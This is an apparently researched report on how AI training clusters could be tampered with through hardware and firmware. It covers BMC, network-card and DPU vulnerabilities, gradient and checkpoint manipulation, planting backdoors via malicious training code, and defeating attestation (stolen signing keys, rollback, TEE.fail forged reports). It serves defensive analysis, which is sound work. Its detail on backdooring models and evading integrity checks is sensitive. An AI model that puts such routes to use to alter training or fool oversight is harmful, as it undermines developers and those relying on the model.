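In early 2026, China restricted imports of the more powerful H200. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) mentions security as one possible motive, alongside support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade. Nvidia later sold only small numbers of H200s there, partly because the government was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). But The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found from procurement records that some Chinese organisations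 with military ties still wanted products containing Nvidia technology. The trade restrictions and continued demand are weak evidence of whether the chips are safe.

China's allegation concerned remote shutdown and tracking rather than tampering with training. A shutdown could stop a training run and tracking could reveal where it was taking place, but neither would change the model's weights.

### Who could compromise the hardware supply chain

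*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is a report from the research organisation RAND that sets out five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority, and five matching levels of security for AI developers. A later RAND report uses the same approach to protect algorithmic insights, the technical knowledge behind a model, and covers 44 attack methods. Both reports are about theft, and their ratings don't transfer directly to tampering, because a tamperer has to make a precise change inside a data centre and keep it there rather than get information out.

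Research on tampering generally assumes a powerful attacker. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could carry out their attack, and that different groups could handle the circuit and the backdoor without detailed knowledge of each other's work. Clements and Lao point out that a government might pressure a designer or factory to alter products meant for export. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists trojans in GPUs and similar accelerators as a way to corrupt models or insert backdoors, but the prototypes support that claim only for models that have already been trained, and on much simpler hardware.

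*CRESS* rates the data-leaking trojan in the Hepp and Sigl microcontroller in more detail. Inserting the trojan requires a high level of intrusion into the supply chain, including changes to both the circuit design and the software compiler, but using it takes only ordinary laboratory equipment. A trojan that targets AI training would probably be hard both to insert and to use, because the model keeps changing.

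## Reported weaknesses in management controllers, network cards and DPUs

Firmware is much easier to alter than a circuit, because an attacker can change it over a network while the server is in use. Researchers and vendors have reported many flaws in the firmware of BMCs, network cards and DPUs, and attackers have exploited a few of the BMC flaws. No published incident involves anyone using such a flaw to alter a model during training.

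### What each device can do by design

A BMC works even when the host is off. It has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, according to *Lights Out*, Moore's 2026 survey of BMC security. With one login, an administrator can use the host's keyboard and screen, turn the host on or off, choose what it boots from and update its firmware. Administrators connect through IPMI, an older management protocol, or Redfish, a newer one.

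A network card is closer to the model's data. It uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without involving the main processor. Training clusters extend this with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the cards in two servers copy data straight from one server's memory to the other's. The cards can also read and write accelerator memory, so a gradient can travel from one GPU to another without passing through either server's main processor.

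A DPU can take over jobs from the host, such as enforcing the rules that keep customers' networks apart or providing the server's storage. When it provides storage, the host uses what looks like a local disk, while the DPU fetches the data from storage elsewhere.

An attacker who controls one of these devices might be able to keep access after the operating system is reinstalled, take over the host, or change tensors in a running job. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and only changing tensors directly alters a model.

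### Ways into a BMC

The most serious recent case is a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware made by American Megatrends (AMI). The flaw, listed as CVE-2024-54085 in the CVE catalogue of publicly reported vulnerabilities, let an attacker on the network become a BMC administrator without a password. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, disclosed it in March 2025 and confirmed it on servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek. AMI released a patch, but each server manufacturer had to pass it on to its own customers.

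On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 16 July as the deadline for action and advises organisations to stop using the product if they can't fix it. The listing shows that attackers use BMC flaws, but it doesn't identify the attackers or their targets, so it isn't evidence of attacks on AI clusters.

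Many BMCs can also be reached from the public internet, where Moore's scan found 83,659 of them. Of the 40,634 management devices that answered IPMI requests, 59% would give anyone who asked data that could help them work out a password. Moore also found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory password, but only six were on the public internet.

These figures cover ordinary servers, and a company training a large model probably keeps its BMCs on a private network. An intruder already inside that network could still find similar weaknesses. Moore used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, which led to 123 confirmed findings. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company, runZero, lists affected products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and others, but withholds most technical details while vendors prepare fixes.

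### Firmware that survives a reinstall

A BMC keeps its firmware on a separate flash chip, so reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks leaves that firmware unchanged. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) demonstrated the risk with an attack called Cloudborne. The researchers rented a whole server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, slightly changed its BMC firmware, returned it, and requested new servers until they got the same one back. Their change was still there, according to TechBeacon's *Public cloud bare-metal*.

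IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware on every BMC before passing a server to another customer, even if the BMC reported that its firmware was up to date. IBM found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness, according to The Register (2019). Companies that train on rented clusters are protected from other users' Rowhammer attacks if they have the machines to themselves, but they may still be exposed to firmware that an earlier customer altered.

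On 28 December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported finding a BMC implant called iLOBleed in HPE's iLO 4 controllers. The malware had been in use since 2020, according to Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware*. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that attackers used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations. Nobody knows who was responsible, according to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*.

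iLOBleed blocked firmware updates and then falsely reported that they had succeeded, according to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*. An administrator who relied on the reported version number would therefore have believed that the controller was clean. HPE (2022) traced the attack to a vulnerability that it had patched in 2017, and said that iLO 5 and the two generations before iLO 4 were not affected.

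Digital signatures should stop a BMC from accepting malicious firmware, but Supermicro took more than a year to make its checks work properly:

- In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed CVE-2024-10237, which NVIDIA's security researchers had found. It let an attacker with administrator access to a BMC install altered firmware despite the signature check.
- In September 2025, Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that the security company Binarly had bypassed the fix. Binarly had also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The two flaws became CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198.
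- In January 2026, Supermicro patched CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, two further bypasses that Binarly had found in the September fixes.

One affected board had a "root of trust" feature meant to protect the start-up process. Ivanov found that it checked only the bootloader, the program that starts the BMC's operating system, so an altered operating system could still run. Ivanov later concluded in *Have you patched?* (2026) that the January patches had closed the known routes. But Supermicro had kept the same signing keys, and on one board the new checks ran in a part of the system that an attacker with full control of the BMC might bypass.

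An attacker needs administrator access to exploit these flaws, or must trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware, as Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes. The flaws are useful to attackers mainly because they make a temporary intrusion permanent. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the official record for CVE-2025-12006, lists no known exploitation.

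AI companies are looking for these problems too. In 2026, Supermicro credited the security team of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, with finding another BMC flaw. Vulners lists it as *CVE-2026-3820 Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability*. Exploiting it also requires administrator access and can permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro knew of no malicious use.

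### From the BMC to the host

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* provides the best evidence that an attacker can take control of a host through its BMC. NVIDIA's security team examined AMI firmware widely used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits. Moore's survey dates the work to 2023. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them.

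After taking control of a BMC, the team used its remote-console functions to change how the host started and got into the host's operating system without a password. Secure boot was off on that machine, but the team confirmed that a BMC could turn it off.

This method requires the host to restart, which would interrupt any training run on it, but an attacker could wait for routine maintenance. Some BMCs can access the host's memory without a restart. Moore cites 2019 research in which HPE's iLO 4 and Dell's iDRAC controllers could directly access a running host's memory without the operating system detecting it.

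An attacker can also move from the host to the baseboard management controller (BMC). On some systems that Moore examined, an administrator on the host can add a BMC account without knowing any BMC password. An intruder who had taken over a host with Rowhammer could add such an account and use it to return after engineers reinstalled the operating system.

### From the host to the model

A BMC normally can't access accelerator memory, so it usually affects training only through the host. An attacker who controls the host can alter the training program, run other programs on the GPUs or overwrite weights, although in a sharded run one server holds only a small slice of the weights.

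The larger risk is that many BMCs share the same flaw. Data centres tend to buy servers with the same configuration, so thousands of machines could share one vulnerable BMC set-up, according to Eclypsium's *BMC&C*. An intruder who reached all of them could alter the training software on every host.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments are therefore more relevant to a BMC attack than the bit-flip experiments. Their malicious loss code planted a backdoor even though the attacker had no access to the training data or weights. Someone attacking through BMCs would still need to adapt the code to the company's training program and distribute it without anyone noticing the change or the slower training. If the attack worked, cleaning every BMC afterwards would not remove the backdoor from the model.

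Sabotage requires much less. According to Eclypsium, CVE-2024-54085 could let an attacker restart servers endlessly or damage hardware with excessive voltage. Engineers would notice either immediately, but an attacker who could repeatedly restart thousands of servers could stop a training run without knowing anything about the model.

NVIDIA's newer systems have a second controller, the HGX management controller, which manages the board that holds the GPUs. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HGX controller. The entry lists data tampering among the possible effects and records no known exploitation. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a software update for both types of controller in September 2025. Control of the HGX controller could help an attacker interfere with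 the GPUs, but the flaw doesn't show that the attacker could change a chosen tensor.

### Network cards, DPUs and switches

Most public information about NVIDIA's networking products comes from short security notices, which describe the type of flaw but rarely demonstrate an attack:

| Flaw | Product | Problem | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23256 | BlueField DPUs; Dell also lists ConnectX | Attackers could manipulate data | By September 2025 |
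| CVE-2025-23299 | BlueField DPUs and ConnectX network cards | A privileged local user could run unauthorised code | By December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-33215 and CVE-2025-33216 | SNAP-4, which provides virtual storage | Errors in calculating memory positions and sizes | 24 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-65094 | BlueField-3 DPUs | An attacker could write data to unintended parts of memory | 28 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24183 | Cumulus Linux, used on network switches | A user could gain higher privileges | August 2026 |

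heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called CVE-2025-23256 the most dangerous flaw in its group and knew of no attacks. UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) also issued a warning about it on 3 September 2025, and Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) followed in February.

Fixes can take time to reach customers. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) listed a patch for CVE-2025-23299 on 29 December 2025. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), a notice about firmware for ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 cards, appeared about nine weeks later, on 3 March 2026.

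CVE-2026-65094, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, is the most worrying flaw in the table for shared clouds. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that it could let an attacker run code. Rankiteo's secondhand summary of the same title adds that an ordinary user of a virtual machine could exploit it. If so, it could help a cloud customer escape from a virtual machine to the DPU that is supposed to isolate it. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists the fixed versions.

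CVE-2025-23299 is less useful for gaining initial access because it requires high privileges on the host. An attacker with those privileges can alter training more easily by changing the software. NVIDIA's March 2026 updates, for example, also covered Megatron-LM, its library for training large language models, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026). The reason to also compromise the network card would be to hide there or to survive a reinstall.

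A compromised card could do more to a running job than a BMC could. Suppose each GPU in Meta's layout has its own card, and the 128 GPUs with the same weights pass partial sums of their gradients around a ring. Each GPU holds about 25 million master weights, but its card carries partial sums for almost all 3.2 billion weights in the group, so the card could influence more than a hundred times as many weights.

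Malicious firmware on a network card could probably examine or alter only a small part of the data passing through, because the card handles traffic mainly in specialised circuits and its general-purpose processors are much slower. A 400-gigabit link carries up to 50 gigabytes per second, or 12.5 billion 32-bit numbers. The attacker would also find it as difficult to choose a useful gradient error as they would with a compromised accelerator.

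Attackers could also use DPUs to tamper with checkpoints if the cluster saves them through storage that the DPUs provide. A change made during saving or loading would come back with every restart from that checkpoint. The weights in a stored checkpoint also stay fixed, which gives the attacker time to calculate the changes. However, a DPU normally handles only the part of the checkpoint that its own server saves or loads. A signature added before the data reached the DPU would reveal any later change.

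| Device under the attacker's control | Survive a reinstall | Take over the host | Change tensors in a running job |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Yes: Cloudborne and iLOBleed | Yes: NVIDIA's tests | Usually only through the host |
| Network card | Possible, because its firmware is on the card | Possible through DMA if nothing restricts it | Plausible for data in transit, but not demonstrated |
| DPU | Possible, because it has its own storage | Possible through DMA or a virtual start-up disk | Plausible for network traffic and checkpoints, but not demonstrated |

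Switches also carry gradients between servers. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) describes updates for the software on NVIDIA's Ethernet and InfiniBand switches, including a fix for a flaw in Cumulus Linux that could let an attacker run code. On 26 August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reported vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, which administrators use to manage InfiniBand networks. Both notices concern systems that carry gradients or manage the network they travel over, but neither shows that an attacker could alter gradients.

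### Checksums and encryption on the cluster network

RDMA traffic usually travels over InfiniBand or RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet. Both add a 32-bit checksum to each packet so that the receiving card can detect accidental damage. Random corruption has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing a matching checksum.

The checksum doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because its formula is public and uses no secret. Suppose a packet contains 12, 7 and 30, and its checksum is their sum, 49. If interference changes the 7 to 15, the sum becomes 57, which doesn't match the checksum, so the receiver rejects the packet. An attacker who changes the 7 to 15 can also change the checksum to 57, and the receiver will accept the packet. The real formula is more complicated, but an attacker can use it in the same way.

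A message authentication code solves this by combining the data with a secret key, so someone who changes the data without knowing the key can't calculate the right code. With a 128-bit code, a random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of success.

NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 can encrypt and authenticate Ethernet traffic in hardware, but operators have to set this up. Both support IPsec, which can protect a packet all the way from one card to another, and MACsec, which protects one link at a time. With MACsec alone, a compromised switch could still change the data, because the switch removes the protection from each incoming packet and adds new protection before sending it on. Version 1.0 of the Ultra Ethernet specification, published in 2025 for AI and supercomputing networks, also includes optional encryption and authentication.

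InfiniBand has no equivalent encryption in its basic standard. Its access keys help stop a program from using the wrong memory, but they are sent unencrypted and don't authenticate the data. Some InfiniBand switches add up gradients to speed up training. They have to read and change the numbers to do this, so end-to-end encryption would prevent it.

Encrypted links don't protect against a compromised network card. The card receives unencrypted data from the GPU and encrypts it, so malicious firmware could change a gradient and then encrypt it correctly. To detect this, the sending accelerator would have to authenticate the data before passing it to the card, and the receiving accelerator would have to check it, which would add work to every exchange.

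### Defences and the records they leave

NVIDIA recommends keeping BMCs on an isolated management network and never connecting them to the internet. Moore also recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network where possible, so that an intruder on one can't easily reach the next. He advises against sharing a network port between the BMC and the host, because the BMC may then be reachable from places the administrators didn't intend. Firewalls on the management network can record every connection, and one BMC contacting another would be a clear warning. But the firewalls would record nothing if an intruder reached the BMC from its own host.

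Moore's first two recommendations for protecting a BMC are to turn off IPMI over the network where possible and to disable the internal channel between the host and the BMC. Redfish, the remaining interface, has also had serious flaws, including CVE-2024-54085. BMC logs can record logins, configuration changes and firmware updates, so NVIDIA advises operators to include them in their normal security monitoring. Operators should send the logs to another machine immediately, because an intruder who controls the BMC may be able to delete or falsify them.

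The main protection against unwanted DMA is the IOMMU, which restricts each device to the memory areas that the operating system permits. If a network card tries to write anywhere else, the IOMMU blocks the attempt and can report a fault identifying the device and address. This would make it much harder for a compromised card to take over the host.

An IOMMU can't check whether a device writes correct data to memory it is allowed to access. A compromised network card needs access to the gradients it sends and receives, so it could still alter them without causing an IOMMU fault. *GPUBreach* also showed that a device can attack the host through data that its driver trusts. Some operators relax or disable IOMMU checks on dedicated training servers because the checks can slow direct transfers between GPUs and network cards.

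On an authenticated link, the receiving card rejects altered packets and can count the failures, which provides useful evidence of tampering in transit. Accidental damage would usually make the ordinary checksum fail too, so a packet with a valid checksum but an invalid authentication code would be suspicious. The most likely innocent explanation would be a mistake in the encryption keys or settings. The operator would need to keep these counts for each link and compare them over time.

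A firmware inventory records the firmware version on every device. NVIDIA's *LTS Releases* lists versions for its supported network cards and DPUs, such as 32.47.2682 for BlueField-3 in February 2026. An operator can check the inventory against this list to find devices that have missed an update or have an unexpected version. But iLOBleed falsified its version number, so an inventory based on what each device reports about itself could miss the compromised ones. The operator needs attestation, which is meant to provide proof from a part of the device that the altered firmware can't control.

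## Code signing, secure boot and attestation for accelerator firmware

Attestation depends on secure boot, because a device can report its firmware accurately only if the first code it runs is genuine. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have both features, which together make it much harder for an intruder to run altered firmware. However, these features can't detect a malicious update that the manufacturer has signed, and they don't check the arithmetic performed during training.

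### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

NVIDIA signs each firmware file with a private key. The GPU uses the matching public key to check that the file came from the holder of the private key and hasn't changed since it was signed. An attacker who could replace the public key could get the GPU to accept malicious firmware signed with their own key, so a chip needs a fixed reference for the genuine public key, such as a fingerprint stored during manufacture. The code that makes the first check has to be fixed too, so chip designers put it in read-only memory.

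The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the start-up sequence:

1. When the GPU powers on, a dedicated security processor called the FSP starts from read-only memory, without any help from the host.
2. The FSP completes its own secure boot while the GPU's driver on the host waits.
3. The driver tells the FSP where to find the next piece of firmware in the host's memory. It also supplies a public key, a signature and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file.
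4. If the signature is valid, the FSP runs that firmware. This in turn checks and loads the software for the GPU System Processor (GSP), the controller that manages the rest of the GPU.

The older Ampere generation needed more stages, and the driver had to coordinate two controllers to complete them.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 by IBM and Ohio State University, adds that some servers have a separate security chip that also checks the FSP's firmware. The GSP software usually comes with the driver, which copies it into unprotected host memory. An intruder on the host could therefore alter the software, but the GPU would not run the altered version.

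AMD's GPUs similarly have a built-in security processor that validates and loads the firmware for other parts of the chip. Google designs both its TPU accelerators and the servers that host them. In its servers, Google's Titan security chip checks the host's boot firmware before the main processor runs it. A company that trains on rented TPUs relies on Google for the accelerator, the firmware and the checks.

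### How attestation works

Secure boot happens inside the device, so a remote operator needs attestation for evidence of the result. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into every H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with hashes of the firmware it has loaded, called measurements, to create a second key for signing reports. Different firmware therefore produces a different signing key.

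A program called a verifier, which usually runs on the customer's side, then checks the GPU:

1. It collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and 64 measurement records, which cover firmware and settings.
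4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected values for that version and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the GPU has failed.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Suppose the verifier sent 2086 yesterday and sends 5831 today. If an attacker has since altered the firmware and submits yesterday's report, the signature is valid but the report contains 2086, so the verifier rejects it.

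These exchanges use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for requesting certificates and measurements from a device and agreeing on encryption keys with it. A verifier that supports SPDM can use the same basic messages with devices from different makers, although it still needs each maker's expected measurements.

An operator should check the settings as well as the firmware. According to the kernel documentation, the FSP can change some settings without a firmware update, including whether ECC is on. An intruder who turned ECC off would make Rowhammer attacks easier without altering any firmware.

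### NIST's guidelines, Caliptra and firmware reviews

NIST SP 800-193, a set of voluntary US guidelines from 2018, recommends three safeguards for device firmware: protection against unauthorised changes, detection of any that occur, and recovery to a known good version. Secure boot and attestation mainly help with the first two. Recovery repairs the device, but not any model weights the device corrupted beforehand.

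Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small block of circuits and firmware that chipmakers can build into their products to check and measure everything that runs later. It is meant to make the first stage of start-up open to inspection. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft article *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Version 2.1 has about 1.6 million logic gates, which is tiny for a modern accelerator, so chip area is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

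It is harder to tell how many accelerators contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. Bryankel describes "broad adoption" but doesn't name any chip that uses it. Development continues, and version 2.2 is on the programme of an industry summit in October 2026. CHIPS Alliance (2026), which runs the project, lists summit speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

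The same programme describes a planned addition to SPDM that would let data-centre operators install their own identity certificates in devices. Early adopters currently have to use vendor-specific messages. An operator with its own certificates would depend less on the maker to identify a device, but would still rely on the maker to specify what the firmware should be.

The Open Compute Project, a group of companies that share data-centre designs, also has a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. An approved security company examines the source code, and may also look at how components interact and how well the device resists physical attack. There is no pass or fail, and the manufacturer decides whether to publish the summary (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025, *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*). An endorsement covers one product with one firmware version, so every update needs another review.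 In one case, the reviewers found it plausible that an attacker could bypass a device's firmware checks by physically disturbing its main chip.

In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a set of specific requirements for devices, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. NCC Group reports that independent reviewers have examined Caliptra's firmware under S.A.F.E. By contrast, Gu and colleagues had to watch the H100's driver to infer much of how the chip starts, because most of the relevant NVIDIA firmware is closed.

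### What a valid attestation report leaves open

NVIDIA describes attestation as confirming that systems are authentic, unmodified and "operating as intended". The first two claims are reasonable as long as the keys are safe, but the last is too strong, because a matching hash identifies the firmware without showing how well it works.

Genuine, signed software can still have serious flaws. *GPUBreach* describes an attack that corrupts a GPU's page tables and then takes over the host through memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver, as The Hacker News reports. The driver was NVIDIA's own, so checking its signature would not have revealed the attack. Measuring the firmware at start-up would also have missed the flipped bits, because page tables are working data that change as programs run.

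Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the way the H100 receives commands. The host can't read or change the commands, but it can change some of the unencrypted information sent with them. A hostile host might therefore be able to repeat, reorder or omit commands to the GSP. The team recommended encrypting this information too and reported its findings to NVIDIA. The result doesn't show that anyone could use the weakness to change a model's weights.

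Sometimes the signature check is faulty. In February 2025, Google disclosed an insecure hash in AMD's check on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out its instructions. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, made it possible to load malicious microcode on machines using AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. AMD released fixes. The flaw was in CPUs, but a similar mistake in an accelerator would undermine every later check. Supermicro's repeated failures to validate BMC firmware show that such mistakes aren't rare.

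Correct firmware can also run on a chip that calculates wrongly. The measurement records contain hashes of firmware and settings, not the results of test calculations, so a GPU with a defective multiplier can pass attestation. A chip with a malicious circuit could also pass, because the maker would have given it a genuine identity key.

### Stolen certificates and malicious updates

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information.

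The leaked certificates were for Windows software, so the theft is not evidence that anyone obtained the keys for GPU firmware. Losing those keys would be more serious. A company can replace a certificate for ordinary software fairly easily, but a GPU's first check relies on code and key references that the maker fixed in the chip. Unless the designers had included a way to retire a key, GPUs already in use would keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen one.

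Someone who stole the firmware signing key would still have to get malicious firmware onto the machines. An attacker inside the vendor could rely on the normal update system to deliver it. If the attacker added malicious code before NVIDIA signed a release, every GPU of that model would accept the release. NVIDIA would probably generate the expected values for attestation from the same release, in which case attestation would pass too.

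Signed software can still contain malicious code. In 2020, SolarWinds discovered that intruders had added a backdoor to its network-management program. The company had signed the altered updates, and up to 18,000 customers had installed them.

If an operator installed a malicious signed update on every GPU in a training cluster, the update would compromise every replica in the same way, as a tampered kernel library would. Averaging or comparing the replicas would therefore not help, but the attacker would still have to find a useful error to introduce from inside an accelerator.

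Operators can reduce the risk of a malicious firmware update by updating a few machines first and comparing their results with those of machines on the old firmware. This comparison would miss code that stays inactive until a later date. Caliptra 2.1 supports "owner-endorsed" code, which lets a device require the data-centre owner's approval as well as the maker's. This would prevent the maker from installing an update without the owner's knowledge, but the owner could still approve malicious code by mistake.

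Another proposal on the summit programme, from Microsoft and KonaSense, would record each part of a BMC's firmware in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. A similar log for accelerators would make it hard to secretly send one customer a malicious version. Someone would still have to examine the code to find malicious code in a version that everyone receives.

### Rollback protection

Old firmware keeps its valid signature even after researchers have found a flaw in it. An intruder who can't sign new firmware may therefore try to install an old version and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. If the minimum is 7, the device rejects version 6 even though the maker signed it.

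The protection is particularly useful for GSP software, which comes with the driver, because an intruder on the host could bring in an older version by installing an older driver. A verifier provides a second defence if the operator sets it to reject versions with known flaws.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that systems in its confidential computing modes with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later don't support a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware blocks the old versions or only that NVIDIA doesn't recommend them. Rollback protection also prevents honest operators from going back to an earlier version if a new one proves unreliable during a training run.

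### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing uses attestation to set up a protected environment that even an administrator of the host can't read or alter. On servers, the environment is usually a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with the Hopper generation.

An H100's operating mode affects how easily someone could tamper with it from the host. In normal mode, according to Gu and colleagues, an administrator on the host can directly read and change the GPU's control settings and memory. Confidential mode blocks access to the protected part of that memory and hides most of the settings. When the team read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control area, roughly 333,000 returned a value in normal mode and only 1,042 did in confidential mode. The team has asked NVIDIA to explain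 what those 1,042 do.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that this mode also blocks any path from the BMC to the customer's data and lets it see only basic information about the GPU's health. All data passing between the CPU and the GPU carry an authentication code, so the receiver can detect changes. A counter on each side is used to detect messages that were recorded and sent again.

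Training on several GPUs also requires protecting the data that pass between them. Hopper has a mode that gives all eight GPUs in a server to one protected virtual machine, but data travel unencrypted over NVLink, the fast connection between those GPUs. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and describes memory encryption as another improvement in Blackwell.

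A large run would need many of these virtual machines, since each covers at most eight GPUs. If each one encrypted and authenticated its gradients before passing them to the network card, a compromised card could no longer alter them without being detected.

Confidential computing doesn't protect against a malicious training program or library inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA also excludes denial of service from its threat model, so a saboteur who controls the host can still stop the run.

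### The cost of confidential training

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) timed training steps on one eight-B200 server with and without confidential computing. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology.

| Model and number format | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
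| 41 billion parameters, bfloat16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit floating point | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper's summary gives the training overhead as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit result. That result may not be typical, because the software may have been poorly tuned for 8-bit numbers. Engineers use them to save time, but this run was slower than the bfloat16 run even without protection.

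Asad and Grunseid found that the calculations took no longer, and attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. If the same 10 to 13% slowdown applied to the 70-day A.X K2 run on 512 B200s, it would add about seven to nine days.

The slowdown for a run that size could be much larger, because nobody measured traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data must pass through the CPU at each end. In these tests, each GPU's encrypted connection to the CPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network link can carry 50. In Meta's layout, each GPU holds gradients for about 3.2 billion weights, or 12.8 gigabytes in 32-bit form. Sending them once would take at least 1.3 seconds at the lower speed and 0.26 seconds at the higher one. Some of that delay could overlap with computation. A newer standard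 called TDISP should eventually let network cards and GPUs communicate directly within the protected environment, but the hardware and software in these tests didn't support it.

Confidential mode also makes some kinds of monitoring harder. It turns off the GPU's performance counters and restricts its precise timers, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. An operator could still time each training step, but would have less detail to work out why a step had slowed down.

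It is unclear whether any large developer trains its main models this way. In September 2025, only Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s with confidential computing in production, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists a Google service from May 2025 for training and running models on such GPUs. Confidential training is therefore available, but that doesn't mean anyone has used it for pretraining across thousands of accelerators.

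### TEE.fail and forged attestation

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can forge the evidence that confidential computing depends on. They built an interposer, a device that fits between a CPU and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. It cost less than $1,000 and needed only secondhand equipment and simple tools. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

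The attack works because Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. By matching repeated ciphertexts, the team recovered a secret key used to authenticate the attestation reports of a fully updated Intel processor. The team could then sign reports falsely stating that any unprotected program was running in a protected environment.

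The researchers took a valid attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting an NVIDIA key. SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine, and the researchers could now forge the evidence for that virtual machine. They ran GPU jobs that passed NVIDIA's attestation even though the jobs were unprotected.

AMD's processors were also vulnerable to the interposer. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it didn't plan a fix because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise said that the research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current processors.

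NVIDIA's position before the disclosure was less clear. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists as a goal preventing interposers on memory connections from leaking data, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". A hobbyist can carry out an interposer attack for less than $1,000, which makes it hard to describe as sophisticated.

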